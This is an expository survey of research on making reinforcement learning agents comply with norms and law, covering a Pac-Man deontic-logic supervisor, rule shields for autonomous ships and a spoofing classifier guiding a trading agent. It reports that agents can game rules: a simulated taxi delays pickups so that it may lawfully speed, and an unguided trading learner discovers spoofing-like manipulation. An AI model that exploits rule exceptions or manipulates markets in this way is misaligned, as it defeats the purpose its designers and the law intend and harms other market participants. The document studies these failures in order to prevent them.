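In another test the rule protected only the blue ghost, and Pac-Man still ate it about once in 100 games. The supervisor's log showed that such violations happened in two situations. Sometimes a ghost had Pac-Man cornered. At other times Pac-Man swallowed a power pellet and the ghost in the same move, so the ghost was not yet scared when the supervisor checked. The researchers found four places in the maze where this could happen and added a norm against entering them when a ghost was near. The violations stopped without any retraining, but the agent scored about 78 fewer points per game.

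### Exceptions, conflicts and duties after a breach

The supervisor uses defeasible deontic logic. Deontic logic deals with obligations and permissions. In a defeasible logic, new information can overturn a conclusion, as often happens in law but never in classical logic.

- A strict rule (x → y) has no exceptions. If something is a sparrow, it is a bird.
- A defeasible rule (x ⇒ y) holds unless something defeats it. If something is a bird, it typically flies.
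- A defeater (x ⇝ y) proves nothing itself and only blocks the opposite conclusion. That something is a penguin blocks the conclusion that it flies.

Programmers can write a permission as a defeater, because a permission imposes no duty and only lifts a prohibition. A superiority relation records which of two conflicting rules wins. The prover can derive an obligation only if an applicable rule supports it and a stronger rule defeats each applicable rule against it.

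Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, illustrates this with a law that forbids drivers to proceed at a red light but lets them turn right if it is safe. The following set adds a conflict and a duty that arises only after a breach:

- R1: red light ⇒ do not proceed.
- R2: turning right, creeping ahead and driving on → proceeding.
- R3: red light and safe ⇝ turn right.
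- R4: moving within 1 metre of another object → unsafe.
- R5: ambulance stuck behind ⇒ proceed. R5 is superior to R1.
- R6: proceeding in breach of R1 ⇒ creep.

| Situation at a red light | Result |
|---|---|
| A pedestrian is within 1 metre | R4 makes the turn unsafe, so R3 does not apply. The car must stop. |
| Nobody is near | R3 lifts the prohibition on turning right, but not on going ahead. The car may stop or turn right. |
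| Nobody is near and an ambulance is stuck behind | R5 defeats R1. The car must proceed. |
| A pedestrian is within 1 metre and the car cannot stop | Every available action breaks R1. R6 makes creeping the least bad. |

Neufeld's 2022 method, which turns the prover's verdicts into punishments, handles the exception well but has trouble with the last two rows. In the ambulance case, the driver obeys R5 and receives no punishment for breaking R1. That seems right when the emergency is outside the driver's control, as in Neufeld's example of speeding to hospital with a dying child. If the agent created the conflict, a designer might want to punish it a little, but the method cannot distinguish the two cases.

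Logicians call a duty like R6 contrary-to-duty. The 2022 method judges each action from the facts before the agent acts. At that point nobody has broken R1, so R6 never applies, and creeping and driving on earn the same punishment. Adding the chosen action to the facts is not enough in Neufeld's example, because the original duty still rules out both alternatives. Neufeld (2024), in *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving*, deals with this by counting violations, so that creeping counts as one and driving on as two. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, use a different method that handles both contrary-to-duty obligations and duties that depend on time.

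The design doesn't depend on one particular logic either. *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (2023) rebuilt the Pac-Man supervisor with answer set programming, a different way of writing and solving logical rules.

### Violations as a separate objective

A supervisor that only filters moves corrects the agent at the last moment, so the agent never learns to plan around the law. Neufeld compares the agent to a car that drives up to private land, learns that it may not enter, and has to turn back, when it could have taken another route from the start.

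The 2022 method therefore consults the prover during training as well. After each action the prover checks whether a prohibition of that action follows from the facts and norms, and the agent receives a second signal:

R_V(s, a) = −p if the prover derives a prohibition of a in state s, and 0 otherwise

The agent learns to predict its game score and its violations separately. It then chooses the action with the highest predicted score from those with the fewest predicted violations.

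With this ordering, the size of the punishment p does not matter. Each policy's violation total is −p times its expected number of violations, discounted over time. Raising p from 1 to 100 multiplies every total by 100 and leaves their order unchanged. The Lagrangian method, by contrast, has to search for the right penalty per violation. Neufeld also tested a version that adds the two forecasts with a weight w on violations, but the designer must still find a large enough w.

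Neufeld trained agents for 9,000 games in a tiny maze with one ghost and tested them on 1,000. The weighted and ordered versions learned the same policy.

| Training | Supervisor filters moves | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | No | 68.5% | 441.7 | 0.851 |
| Score and violations | No | 82.0% | 433.7 | 0.142 |
| Score only | Yes | 46.6% | 25.2 | 0.000 |
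| Score and violations | Yes | 86.3% | 448.2 | 0.001 |

Training on violations removed five-sixths of them, and filtering removed the rest. Filtering alone ruined the agent's play. *Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Neufeld, 2023) considered a wider range of norms and similarly found that both techniques are flawed and work best together.

In a larger maze, the agent could no longer store a value for every position and had to estimate values from a few features. Under strict ordering, Pac-Man then stayed at its starting point, where it could not eat a ghost. This is a serious practical weakness, because an agent that puts compliance first may fail to act at all if it estimates that every useful action carries some risk of violation. The weighted version played, winning 91.9% of its games and eating about 34 ghosts in 1,000 games. An agent trained on score alone, with the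 supervisor filtering its moves, ate about 43, so the perfect record from 2021 was probably due in part to the small sample.

Neufeld then added a permission to eat blue ghosts. In the tiny maze, the agents went back to eating them as often as if no norm existed, as they should have. In the larger maze, the weighted agent ignored the permission because its features counted nearby ghosts without recording their colour. A correct proof is of little use in training if the agent cannot observe a distinction on which the law depends. Once Neufeld gave each colour its own feature, the agent ate 0.813 blue ghosts and 0.020 orange ones per game.

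### The Pinocchio pipeline

Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, builds on Neufeld's agent. Pinocchio stands for a learner that pursues reward, and Jiminy Cricket for the adviser that tells it right from wrong. As in Neufeld's ordered version, the agent separately predicts reward (Q_R(s, a)) and violations (Q_V(s, a)), and compares actions by violations before reward. Q_V counts violations as a negative number.

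In one of Alcaraz's examples, an autonomous taxi approaches a customer in a city with a 50 km/h speed limit, and there is a parking spot nearby.

| Action | Q_R | Q_V |
|---|---|---|
| Stop on the road | 100 | −1 |
| Drive at 30 km/h | 40 | 0 |
| Drive at 50 km/h | 60 | 0 |
| Drive at 70 km/h | 80 | −1 |

The first comparison eliminates stopping and speeding, and the second selects 50 km/h.

Alcaraz advises against penalties because an unbounded reward can always outweigh them. Multiplying the reward by zero after a violation also fails, because a second violation then brings no further penalty and an agent facing a loss can cancel it by breaking a norm. The argument against penalties is strongest where reward has no clear ceiling, as in trading or sales. In the 2021 Pac-Man game, a penalty above 2,170 would outweigh the gain from any violation that was certain to occur, but a one-in-a-hundred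 risk of a violation might still be worth taking. Under strict ordering, the agent avoids even that risk if a safer action exists.

A filter that checks only the next action can also let an agent move, one lawful step at a time, into a position where every action is unlawful. Q_V is meant to prevent this by accounting for future violations, but discounting weakens it. Suppose the agent can either commit one violation now or avoid it and face two unavoidable violations ten steps later. With a discount factor of 0.9, the two later violations count as 2 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.7, so the agent prefers them to the single violation now. Alcaraz therefore recommends a discount factor of 1 for Q_V in tasks that end, so that distant violations count in full. The reported factor in the taxi experiments is 0.99.

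In those experiments, a simulated taxi on a 10 × 10 grid trained for 2 million steps under norms against speeding, driving on the pavement and stopping on the road. It earned 77 out of a possible 79 points without a violation. In a second version, it earned the maximum by waiting until evening to collect its passenger. The norms excused speeding when a taxi was running late, the simulation treated a taxi carrying a passenger in the evening as late, and waiting with an empty cab carried no penalty.

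Alcaraz uses the term norm avoidance for cases where an agent breaks no norm as written because it brings about the exception itself, and compares this to people adopting dogs during the COVID-19 lockdowns so that they could go out. Each exception a designer adds to make the rules fairer is another the agent can exploit. Alcaraz proposes recording whether the agent's own choices made an exception more likely. If they did, the agent tries to avoid relying on that exception, though avoiding a real violation takes priority. One variant excuses the agent if it had to trigger the exception to reach another legitimate goal. This restores some of the attention to a rule's purpose that Fuller demanded, but the designer has to list the legitimate goals.

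Alcaraz also offers a less strict version, which keeps every action whose Q_V is within a set tolerance of the best value. This lets the agent trade violations for reward again, within a limit. With a tolerance of 1, the taxi took a shortcut over the pavement, committing one violation for more reward.

In *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Makarova and Abbas (2025) build the leeway into the norm itself. One of their constraints requires a robot to have at least a 0.85 probability of reaching a goal without entering a hazard. Their algorithm starts from a policy that meets the constraint. In each state it discards actions that would push the probability below the threshold, switches to the best remaining action if that raises the reward, and repeats until the policy stops changing. They prove that the final policy satisfies the constraint and that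 no single permitted change would improve the policy.

A better policy may still exist. On a six-state map with that constraint, even the best setting for random exploration found the optimal policy in only 42 of 100 runs. The method also needs the probabilities of moving between states, and it does not yet handle conflicting norms. Makarova and Abbas concede that a threshold can look arbitrary, but reply that engineers often derive one from component failure rates. A statute that simply forbids unfair practices provides no such rate from which to derive a threshold.

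### Deciding what counts as eating

All these systems start from labels. In Pac-Man, moving into the same cell as a scared ghost counts as eating it, and the game's code makes this unambiguous. Neufeld's 2022 experiment shows how a vaguer term would be added. Its main norm requires Pac-Man to be benevolent. Nothing defines benevolence, but one rule states that eating a person counts as not being benevolent. In another rule, Neufeld stipulated that eating a blue ghost counts as eating a person, so the resulting prohibition is the same as a plain ban on eating blue ghosts.

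The 2024 paper has an example closer to law, in which accessing file X counts as violating patient privacy. Suppose a hospital's agent never opens file X but infers the patient's illness from a pharmacy bill. If no rule mentions such inferences, the prover derives no prohibition and the supervisor allows the action, just as it would allow a plainly harmless one. Hart thought somebody had to take responsibility for deciding a case in the penumbra. Here the supervisor allows the action without anyone making that decision, and the log records no violation to review.

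A defender of the logical approach can answer that lawyers also argue about what counts as what, and that writing down the "counts as" rules at least lets people inspect, dispute and replace them. In *Normative Narrator*, Neufeld and van Berkel (2026) built a supervisor that explains why it allowed one action and not the others, which should make a bad rule easier to find.

Alcaraz's pipeline also weighs the parties' arguments. Each party has a model of its views, called an avatar, which contributes arguments and specifies which other arguments they attack. For a norm against stopping on the road, the taxi company's avatar contributes the argument that taxis are exempt, and the police avatar contributes the counterargument that the exemption lapses if there is parking nearby. The program accepts an argument if nothing attacks it or if accepted arguments attack all of its attackers. Nothing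 attacks the police argument, so the program accepts it and rejects the exemption, and the norm applies again. If two arguments attack each other, a ranking of the parties can break the tie.

Rules can also come from decided cases. In *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Dargasz, 2025), an agent learns them from a "moral judge", a person or group that corrects it case by case. In one example, a delivery robot passes a drowning person because it has no rule about drowning. The judge's correction gives it a reason to attempt a rescue, and later corrections can teach it which reasons take priority.

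This is a good answer where the parties disagree about a case they have foreseen, and it makes mistakes easier to correct, but someone still has to decide what the law means. In Alcaraz's example, somebody has set thresholds for "near", a word that is vague in degree, so that parking is "near" if it is within 40 metres and has at least ten free spaces. The open texture also remains. Suppose a taxi rolls at walking pace, without halting, while its passenger climbs in. No avatar has been given an argument about whether that is "stopping". And if the arguments about a norm stay balanced even after the ranking, the program treats the norm as inapplicable, which resolves doubt in the agent's favour. A more cautious designer could choose the opposite default, but either choice is a decision about the law.

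The prover also needs basic facts as input. Programmers can write tests for speed and distance by hand. For images, sounds or text, Alcaraz suggests extracting the facts with a classifier or a large language model, although this takes more computing power and is harder to set up. That model would then determine what counts as "stopping" in doubtful cases, before the prover receives the facts.

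## Collision rules at sea: a shield that blocks non-compliant manoeuvres

The Pac-Man supervisor checked one move at a time, so its agent could still reach a position where every move broke a norm. That weakness matters more at sea, where a large ship may need minutes to get out of another ship's way. The traffic rules for ships come from the 1972 Convention on the International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea, known as the COLREGs.

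When two power-driven ships risk colliding, the COLREGs assign each a role. A give-way vessel must turn away visibly, and a stand-on vessel must hold its course and speed. If two ships cross, the one with the other on its starboard (right-hand) side gives way. If they meet head-on, both turn to starboard. An overtaking ship keeps clear of the ship it overtakes.

The roles are fairly rule-like, but the duties attached to them are standards. Rule 8 requires action in "ample time" and with regard to "good seamanship", and Rule 6 requires a "safe speed". Rule 2(b) requires mariners to consider special circumstances that "may make a departure from these Rules necessary to avoid immediate danger". Software now has to cope with this wording, because the international safety code for autonomous ships, adopted in 2026, requires them to comply with the COLREGs, according to *Auditable and Deployable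 Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines* (Lercher, Mahesh and colleagues, 2026).

### Shields that plan ahead

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) brought shields into reinforcement learning. The designer supplies a specification of what must never happen and a rough model of how the environment can behave. The specification uses temporal logic, with G for "always", F for "at some point", X for "at the next step" and U for "until".

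Their running example is a water tank that holds 100 litres. Up to 1 litre flows out each second, and an open valve lets in between 1 and 2. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and after each change the valve must keep its new setting for three seconds. One line of the specification is

G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close))

At every moment, if the valve is open now and closed one second later, it must also be closed two and three seconds from now.

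A program turns the specification and the model into a game between two players. The environment picks any water level that the model allows, and the agent opens or closes the valve. The program works out the winning region, which contains every position from which the agent can obey the specification forever, whatever the environment does. The shield permits an action only if it is certain to keep the game in that region. For the tank, the program calculates that the agent may not open the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, a limit the designer did not specify. At 94 litres, three seconds of maximum inflow with no outflow would fill the tank.

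A shield can also let the agent choose an action first and replace it if it is unsafe. This works even on an agent that has finished training. In a test with a simulated car driving around a block, the shielded agent never crashed, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training.

Alshiekh and colleagues say the main drawback is that the shield needs a model. If the real tank can fill faster than the model allows, the guarantee no longer holds. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) addresses the case where the probabilities of an action's outcomes are unknown. Its method samples every action many times and puts an interval around each probability. For example, if an outcome never occurs in 100 trials, a 95% interval still includes probabilities up to 3.6%. The shield then assumes the worst values within the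 intervals.

In their experiments, shields built on single estimates often missed the required safety level when there were few samples. The robust shields met it but earned less reward, though the difference shrank with more data. In one version of Pac-Man, small samples left the intervals so wide that no robust shield could meet the requirement.

This is also a weaker kind of guarantee, because it holds only with a chosen confidence (95% in the experiments) and keeps the probability of a violation below a limit p, which can be above zero. The agent can divide p unevenly among future states. If p is 5% and two next states are equally likely, the agent may accept a 10% risk in one if it accepts none in the other. For a legal prohibition, any p above zero is open to the same objection as the sales agent's permitted rate of unfair sales.

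### The encounter rules as formulas

Krasowski and Althoff (2024), in *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea*, wrote the COLREGs' rules for two power-driven ships in temporal logic and built a shield around them. Their rulebook has an order of priority:

1. R1: in an emergency, carry out an emergency manoeuvre until the emergency is over.
2. R3, R4 and R5: give way when crossing, meeting head-on or overtaking. These have equal priority.
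3. R6: as the stand-on vessel, do not turn.

The missing rule, R2, requires a "safe speed". The formula treats any speed up to a fixed maximum as safe, and the simulated ship cannot exceed that maximum, so the agent cannot break the rule. Under the real Rule 6, a safe speed depends on visibility, traffic and how quickly the ship can stop.

With their numbers filled in and the labels simplified, R3 is

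G( lasting_crossing → ( F[0 s, 130 s] turned_to_starboard ∧ F[60 s, 200 s] ¬collision_course ) )

The formula applies whenever a crossing begins in which this ship must give way and which will last at least 60 seconds. Within 130 seconds, the ship must have turned at least 20 degrees to starboard. At some moment between 60 and 200 seconds after the crossing begins, the two ships must no longer be on a collision course. The 130 seconds are a reaction time of 60 seconds plus a manoeuvre time of 70, and the 200 seconds are the reaction time plus twice the manoeuvre time.

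| Wording or idea in the COLREGs | What stands in for it |
|---|---|
| Action in "ample time" | A turn within 130 seconds, and no collision course by 200 seconds |
| A turn that the other ship can readily see | At least 20 degrees |
| Keeping one's course | A change of less than 10 degrees |
| Meeting on nearly opposite courses | Within 5 degrees of exactly opposite |
| Risk of collision | Courses that would bring the ships within about two ship lengths in the next 420 seconds |
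| Immediate danger | Predicted positions that overlap within 180 seconds |
| "Safe speed" | The ship's top speed, 9.5 metres per second |
| "Good seamanship" | Nothing |

The formulas take one boundary directly from the COLREGs, which say a ship is overtaking if it comes up from more than 22.5 degrees behind the other ship's beam, the line straight out from its side. The numbers in the table come from Krasowski and Althoff. *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (Müller, Finkeldei and colleagues, 2025), which Krasowski and Althoff co-wrote, describes them as based on domain knowledge of open-sea navigation. For example, the 60 seconds represent how long a human operator needs to decide whether an encounter will persist.

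Krasowski and Althoff give a second, non-legal reason for their values. Designers must tune them by hand so that a ship can obey all the formulas together. For example, if the ship detects an encounter too late, an emergency may interrupt its turn. They cite no court decision for any of the values. Müller and colleagues say they kept the same parameters, but their manoeuvre time is 75 seconds instead of 70, probably because their simulator advances in steps of 15 seconds.

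A fixed time also corresponds to different distances at different closing speeds. In 130 seconds, two ships closing at a combined 8 metres per second cover about 1 kilometre, while two closing at 18 metres per second cover 2.3 kilometres. The formula gives both pairs the same deadline for the turn, but a human officer judging "ample time" would normally want the faster pair to act at a greater distance.

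### From formulas to permitted manoeuvres

Krasowski and Althoff's program works out the permitted actions while the ship sails, whereas Alshiekh and colleagues solve a game in advance. The program uses a statechart, which is a diagram of the situations the ship can be in and the events that move it from one to another.

| Situation | Actions the agent may choose |
|---|---|
| No encounter | Any combination of seven accelerations and seven turning rates |
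| Stand-on vessel | Hold course and speed |
| Give-way vessel (crossing, head-on or overtaking) | Turns that begin a verified manoeuvre |
| Emergency | The emergency controller's action |

An action mask enforces the table by removing every action the table does not allow before the agent chooses. The learned policy therefore has the most freedom when no other ship is in the way. When its own ship must give way, the policy chooses among the verified manoeuvres, and in the other two situations it has no choice.

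To find the manoeuvres for a give-way vessel, the program simulates turns in the required direction, each lasting 40 seconds and changing the course by at least 20 degrees. It assumes that the other ship holds its course and speed, and enlarges that ship's outline by a safety margin. A manoeuvre passes if the ships never overlap and are no longer on a collision course at the end. If none passes, the program extends each candidate by another 40 seconds, in which the vessel either turns further or sails straight on at the same or a higher speed, and repeats this up to a total of 200 seconds.

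The emergency test is more cautious, because by then the other ship may be breaking the rules. The program computes a reachable set, which contains every position the other ship could occupy at each moment of the next 180 seconds. It assumes a top speed of 10 metres per second and a maximum acceleration of 0.045 metres per second squared in any direction. A ship moving at 5 metres per second would travel 900 metres in that time if it held its course and speed. Constant acceleration at the maximum could shift it from that point by ½ × 0.045 × 180², or 729 metres, although the assumed top speed rules out some of those positions. The program then enlarges the set to account for the ship's length and width. If the agent's own ship would enter the set by holding its course and speed, the statechart switches to emergency.

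A fixed controller then takes over. It normally steers for a point behind the other ship's stern. If the other ship is coming almost straight at its own, the controller turns 90 degrees instead. If the other ship is approaching from behind and is still far away, the controller speeds up, provided the prediction shows that this will end the emergency.

### Training and results

Krasowski and Althoff generated 2,000 dangerous encounters because real traffic data contains very few. In each, two ships started about 2 to 3.5 kilometres from the point where they would come closest. The other ship followed a nearly straight path and did not react to the agent. The researchers trained the agent on 70% of the encounters and tested it on the rest.

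The researchers compared three kinds of agent, training ten copies of each for 3 million steps. The baseline agent earned 50 points for reaching its goal and lost 50 for a collision, with smaller rewards and penalties for progress, speed and straying from the direct path. The rule-reward agent also received a penalty meant to encourage COLREGs compliance, the usual approach in earlier work. The third agent had the same rewards as the rule-reward agent but trained with the shield on. They also tested the first two agents with a shield added after training.

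| Agent | Shield on during the test | Reached the goal | Collided | Violations per run | Time steps under emergency control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | No | 86.8% | 3.13% | 2.65 | – |
| Rule-reward | No | 90.7% | 2.85% | 2.24 | – |
| Baseline | Yes | 44.0% | 0% | 0 | 10.06% |
| Rule-reward | Yes | 47.6% | 0% | 0 | 9.96% |
| Trained with the shield | Yes | 86.3% | 0% | 0 | 6.18% |

The extra penalty reduced violations by only about a sixth. The shield eliminated them but lowered the goal rate by about four percentage points compared with the rule-reward agent. Adding the shield only after training nearly halved the goal rate, probably because it led the agents into situations they had rarely met before. Neufeld's Pac-Man agent also played badly when a filter corrected it only after training.

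The violation figures count every time step in which a stand-on vessel broke its duty, but they count a failed give-way encounter only once, so one long illegal turn can count for more than several failures to give way. They also leave out the emergency rule.

The researchers then tested the agents on 49 encounters from ship-tracking data recorded off the US coast in January 2019. Without a shield, the baseline and rule-reward agents each collided in two of 490 runs (0.41%). No shielded agent collided, but such a small difference is weak evidence about real traffic. Training with the shield made no significant difference to the goal rate in these tests.

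### What the proof covers

Krasowski and Althoff prove that the statechart matches their rulebook and that every action the mask allows complies with it. They observed no collisions in their tests but did not prove that none can occur. The proof establishes very little about emergencies. They concede that the COLREGs do not explain how to interpret "minimize risk", so they could neither specify it formally nor verify that their controller does it. R1 requires an "emergency manoeuvre", and the formula counts whatever the controller does as one, so the agent obeys R1 by definition.

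Road traffic is easier in this respect because designers of self-driving cars can build an emergency manoeuvre around a state that stays safe indefinitely, whereas the COLREGs do not describe such a state for ships. Many road rules also suit temporal logic well. Alshiekh and colleagues mention staying in the correct lane, stopping at red lights and keeping to the speed limit. But a duty to drive carefully is no easier to write as a formula than "good seamanship".

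The proof also does not show that a compliant manoeuvre always exists. A shield based on a solved game cannot run out of safe actions as long as its model is right, but the search for give-way manoeuvres can fail to find one. Krasowski and Althoff leave to future work a proof that their numbers prevent this.

Finally, the proof assumes open water, perfect observation of the other ship and no fixed obstacles. Suppose a stand-on vessel has a life raft directly ahead. Rule 2(b) would almost certainly allow it to turn, and good seamanship would require it to. But the mask only permits the vessel to hold course and speed, so it would hit the raft while complying with every formula in the rulebook. A designer could add rafts to the model, but "special circumstances" has open texture, so no list of exceptions would be complete.

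A maritime court would ask whether the ship acted in ample time in the circumstances of the case. A turn within 130 seconds would be useful evidence, but the court could still find that the ship turned too late. The court could also excuse a ship that did not satisfy the formula.

### Searching for situations where the agent fails

The mask works because there are only a few actions to check. Müller and colleagues wanted an agent that could steer and accelerate freely, so they gave up the guarantee and tried to improve the training instead. Their method, falsification, searches for encounters in which the current policy breaks a give-way rule. An optimiser steers the second ship, which must also obey the rules. The agent then trains on these encounters.

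To guide the search, the researchers measure by how much the agent kept or broke a rule, mostly in seconds. If a ship turns 15 degrees when the rule requires 20, it falls short by 5 degrees, or about six seconds of turning at its maximum rate. The optimiser can then look for steering that increases the shortfall, which it could not do if manoeuvres were only labelled "legal" or "illegal".

On ordinary random scenarios, agents trained in this way complied in 89 to 90% of the encounters that triggered a rule, compared with 78% for an agent trained on random scenarios. On deliberately difficult scenarios, the compliance rates were about 72 to 73% and 36%, respectively. However, the share of goals reached on the ordinary scenarios fell sharply, from 75% to about 45%.

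These results also show that a compliance rate can mislead when it includes situations where the rule doesn't apply. A formula such as "if there is an encounter, give way" is true whenever there is no encounter. When the researchers counted those cases too, every agent scored above 95% on the ordinary scenarios, and the large difference between them almost disappeared. A regulator given such a figure should ask how often the rule applied.

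### More than two ships

Both studies cover only two-ship encounters because the COLREGs assign duties between pairs of ships, and those duties can conflict when a third ship is involved. For example, a ship must hold its course while another overtakes it, but it must turn if a third is crossing from starboard. The COLREGs do not specify which duty prevails, and Krasowski and Althoff conclude that nobody can formally verify compliance in such cases until regulators do.

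Lercher and colleagues propose a way to plan without waiting for regulators. They use only the priorities in the COLREGs, which put avoiding collisions above giving way and standing on but don't rank those two duties against each other. A ship's private aims, such as a shorter route, come below all three, so a faster trip never justifies a worse legal result. The planner treats the encounter as a game and looks for an equilibrium, a set of routes in which no ship could do better by changing its own route alone.

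The researchers tested seven encounters with two to four ships, and none ended in a collision. In one, three ships approach each other in a triangle, and each must give way to one ship and stand on for another. The planner has all three turn to starboard, so each breaks its stand-on duty. For each violation, an automatic audit checks whether the ship could have followed the broken rule without doing worse on a higher-priority or unranked duty. It found no such case in any of the seven encounters.

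But what counts as "unavoidable" depends partly on how the duty to give way is weighed against the duty to stand on, which the law does not specify. Where the two duties conflict, the audit excuses a breach of either. To choose among the remaining equilibria, the planner first compares them on collisions, then adds up the breaches of both duties on a common scale and picks the equilibrium with the best total. The designers chose that scale, and a different one could favour different routes.

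The audit can also detect a ship that ignores the law. The abstract reports success in all tested cases, but the paper's results show detection in only three out of four. In the fourth, the supposed offender was the stand-on vessel and sailed straight ahead as it should have, so the audit was right not to flag it.

The method makes it easy to change the law's priorities. Adding a rule that duties towards certain vessels, such as fishing boats, come first cut the number of lawful equilibria in one three-ship encounter from 92 to 50. The 42 that disappeared were those in which a power-driven ship failed to give way to the fishing boat.

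The planner does not learn, and in these tests each ship committed to a complete route before the encounter began. The planner takes its give-way and stand-on formulas from Krasowski and Althoff's work. It can therefore rank the duties among several ships, but a designer still has to supply the numbers for how soon and how far each ship must turn.

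## Spoofing in markets: a classifier that shapes a trading agent

A shield needs a formula for the forbidden conduct. Krasowski and Althoff could write one for ships, although they had to choose many of its numbers themselves. Spoofing has no accepted formula, but a classifier can learn from examples of it. In *Learning Not to Spoof*, Byrd (2022) trained a classifier on simulated spoofing and used its score to steer a learning trading agent away from it.

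### One spoof, order by order

*USA v. Michael Coscia* (Ripple, 2017), the opinion upholding Coscia's conviction, describes one round of trading in copper futures that lasted about two-thirds of a second. Prices in that market move in steps of 5.

1. Coscia's program offered five contracts at 32755, above the market price.
2. It placed large bids at 32740, then 32745, then 32750.
3. The price rose, somebody bought the five contracts at 32755, and the program cancelled the large bids.
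4. It bid for five contracts at 32750.
5. It offered 184 contracts in total, at 32770 and then 32765.
6. The price fell, somebody sold it five contracts at 32750, and the program cancelled the large offers.

The round gained one price step on five contracts. Coscia's program repeated it tens of thousands of times and made $1.4 million.

Each of these orders would be lawful if the trader wanted it to fill. Traders offer above the market and bid in large sizes every day, and they may cancel an order in good faith. The decoys are recognizable only in comparison with the program's other orders. On a second exchange where Coscia used the same method, 0.5% of the large orders traded, compared with about 52% of the small ones.

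The order of events matters too. Byrd gives two sequences built from the same eight actions, where "buy" and "sell" are immediate trades and "bid" is an offer to buy slightly below the best current bid:

| | Sequence |
|---|---|
| Spoofing | buy, bid, bid, bid, sell, cancel, cancel, cancel |
| Not spoofing | bid, cancel, sell, bid, bid, buy, cancel, cancel |

In the spoofing sequence, the trader has three bids on the book when it sells, and they may have raised the price. In the other sequence, it has no bids on the book when it sells. A cost function that adds up the costs of single actions gives both sequences the same total, so the classifier has to classify whole sequences.

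### The simulated market

Public market data is anonymous, so researchers cannot tell which orders came from the same trader. Some earlier researchers inserted artificial spoofing into historical prices, but the traders in a historical record cannot react to it. Byrd instead used ABIDES, an open-source market simulator in which every trader is a program that responds to the others.

The market had 1,010 background traders. Five hundred placed bids and offers at random around a private estimate of the stock's value, and another 500 traded whenever the market price differed from their own estimate. A spoofer can fool the remaining ten, fast traders who predicted short-term price moves from the balance of bids and offers on the order book.

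Byrd then wrote a spoofer by hand. It bought shares, placed bids just under the best bid, and kept moving them to keep them close to the market without filling. When the price had risen, it sold its shares and cancelled the bids. Byrd simulated 1,160 trading days, including 200 in which the program ran in an "honest" mode without the decoy bids. Spoofing was profitable, and the order-book traders lost money because of it. The other traders gained slightly, presumably because the order-book traders had been exploiting them.

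### Training the classifier

Byrd recorded every order and cancellation and cut each trader's day into sequences of twenty actions. This gave 2,611,707 sequences, of which 84,666 (3.2%) came from the spoofer. Byrd labelled a sequence as spoofing if the spoofer produced it outside its honest mode, and as not spoofing otherwise.

The data included four features of each action: whether it was an order or a cancellation, whether it concerned buying or selling, its price relative to the market, and its size. The first two worked best together, so the final classifier uses only those. It is a convolutional neural network, which detects patterns across neighbouring actions, and it outputs a score Θ (theta) from 0 to 1.

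Byrd held back a fifth of the sequences for testing, about 505,000 honest ones and 17,000 from the spoofer. The classifier raised 36 false alarms and missed one spoofing sequence.

### Two uses of the score

The trading agent used Q-learning, a method that estimates Q(s, a), the total future reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s. The state consisted of yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent held shares or had open orders. The agent could buy at once, place bids below the market, refresh or cancel them, sell its shares, or wait. Its reward was the profit or loss from each completed trade, minus a small charge for every request to the exchange.

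Byrd's reward shaping changes what the agent earns. When the agent closes a profitable position, it receives

r′ = r × (1 − Θ)

where r is the original reward and Θ is the score of its last twenty actions. A profit of $1,000 counts as $950 if the score is 0.05, but as only $100 if the score is 0.9. Because the multiplier applies only to profits, an agent cannot use it to shrink a loss, which was one of Alcaraz's objections to multiplying rewards.

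Action reranking changes how the agent chooses. The unguided agent picks actions at random, favouring those with higher values:

P(a|s) = e^Q(s, a) / Σⱼ e^Q(s, j)

The sum runs over all available actions j. Before each choice, the reranking agent adds every candidate action to its recent history, asks the classifier for a score, and multiplies that action's value by (1 − Θ):

P(a|s) = e^(Q(s, a) × (1 − Θₐ)) / Σⱼ e^(Q(s, j) × (1 − Θⱼ))

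Suppose placing a bid has a value of 3 and waiting has a value of 1. The unguided agent bids 88% of the time. If the classifier scores the bid at 0.9 and waiting at 0, the bid's value falls to 0.3 and the agent bids 33% of the time. Even with a score of 1, it would still bid 27% of the time. Unlike the mask on the ships, reranking therefore makes an action less likely without removing it.

When the value of bidding is negative, the formula also makes the agent more likely to bid as the score rises. If bidding is worth −2 and waiting −1, the unguided agent bids 27% of the time. A score of 1 raises the value of bidding from −2 to 0, and the agent then bids 73% of the time. Byrd's agents were profitable on average, so this may have happened rarely, but a designer who copies the formula should first shift all values above zero.

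### Scores and profits

Byrd compared the guided agents with two fixed policies, one honest and one that spoofs, and with two unguided learners. The restricted learner could only buy, sell or wait, while the other could take any available action and was instructed only to maximise profit. Each learner trained for ten simulated days and traded for ten more, and Byrd repeated this ten times.

| Agent | Mean score Θ | Agent's daily profit ($) | Order-book traders' daily result ($) |
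|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed honest policy | 0.000 | 517 | −1,654 |
| Fixed spoofing policy | 0.842 | 48,627 | −158,853 |
| Restricted learner | 0.000 | 405 | −1,776 |
| Unconstrained learner | 0.755 | 61,764 | −756,587 |
| Guided by reranking | 0.043 | 21,871 | −83,964 |
| Guided by reward shaping | 0.072 | 19,987 | −86,130 |

The last column leaves out the order-book trader with the fastest connection, whose results Byrd reports separately. The column's figures appear to be averages per trader, because if they are read that way, the gains and losses of everyone in the market sum to roughly zero.

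The unconstrained learner clearly shows the danger. Nobody told it to spoof, and no single action available to it was unlawful, yet it found a strategy that the classifier scored almost as highly as deliberate spoofing. *Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015) had earlier modelled manipulation as reinforcement learning, but it defined the manipulative actions in advance, so the agent only had to learn when they were profitable.

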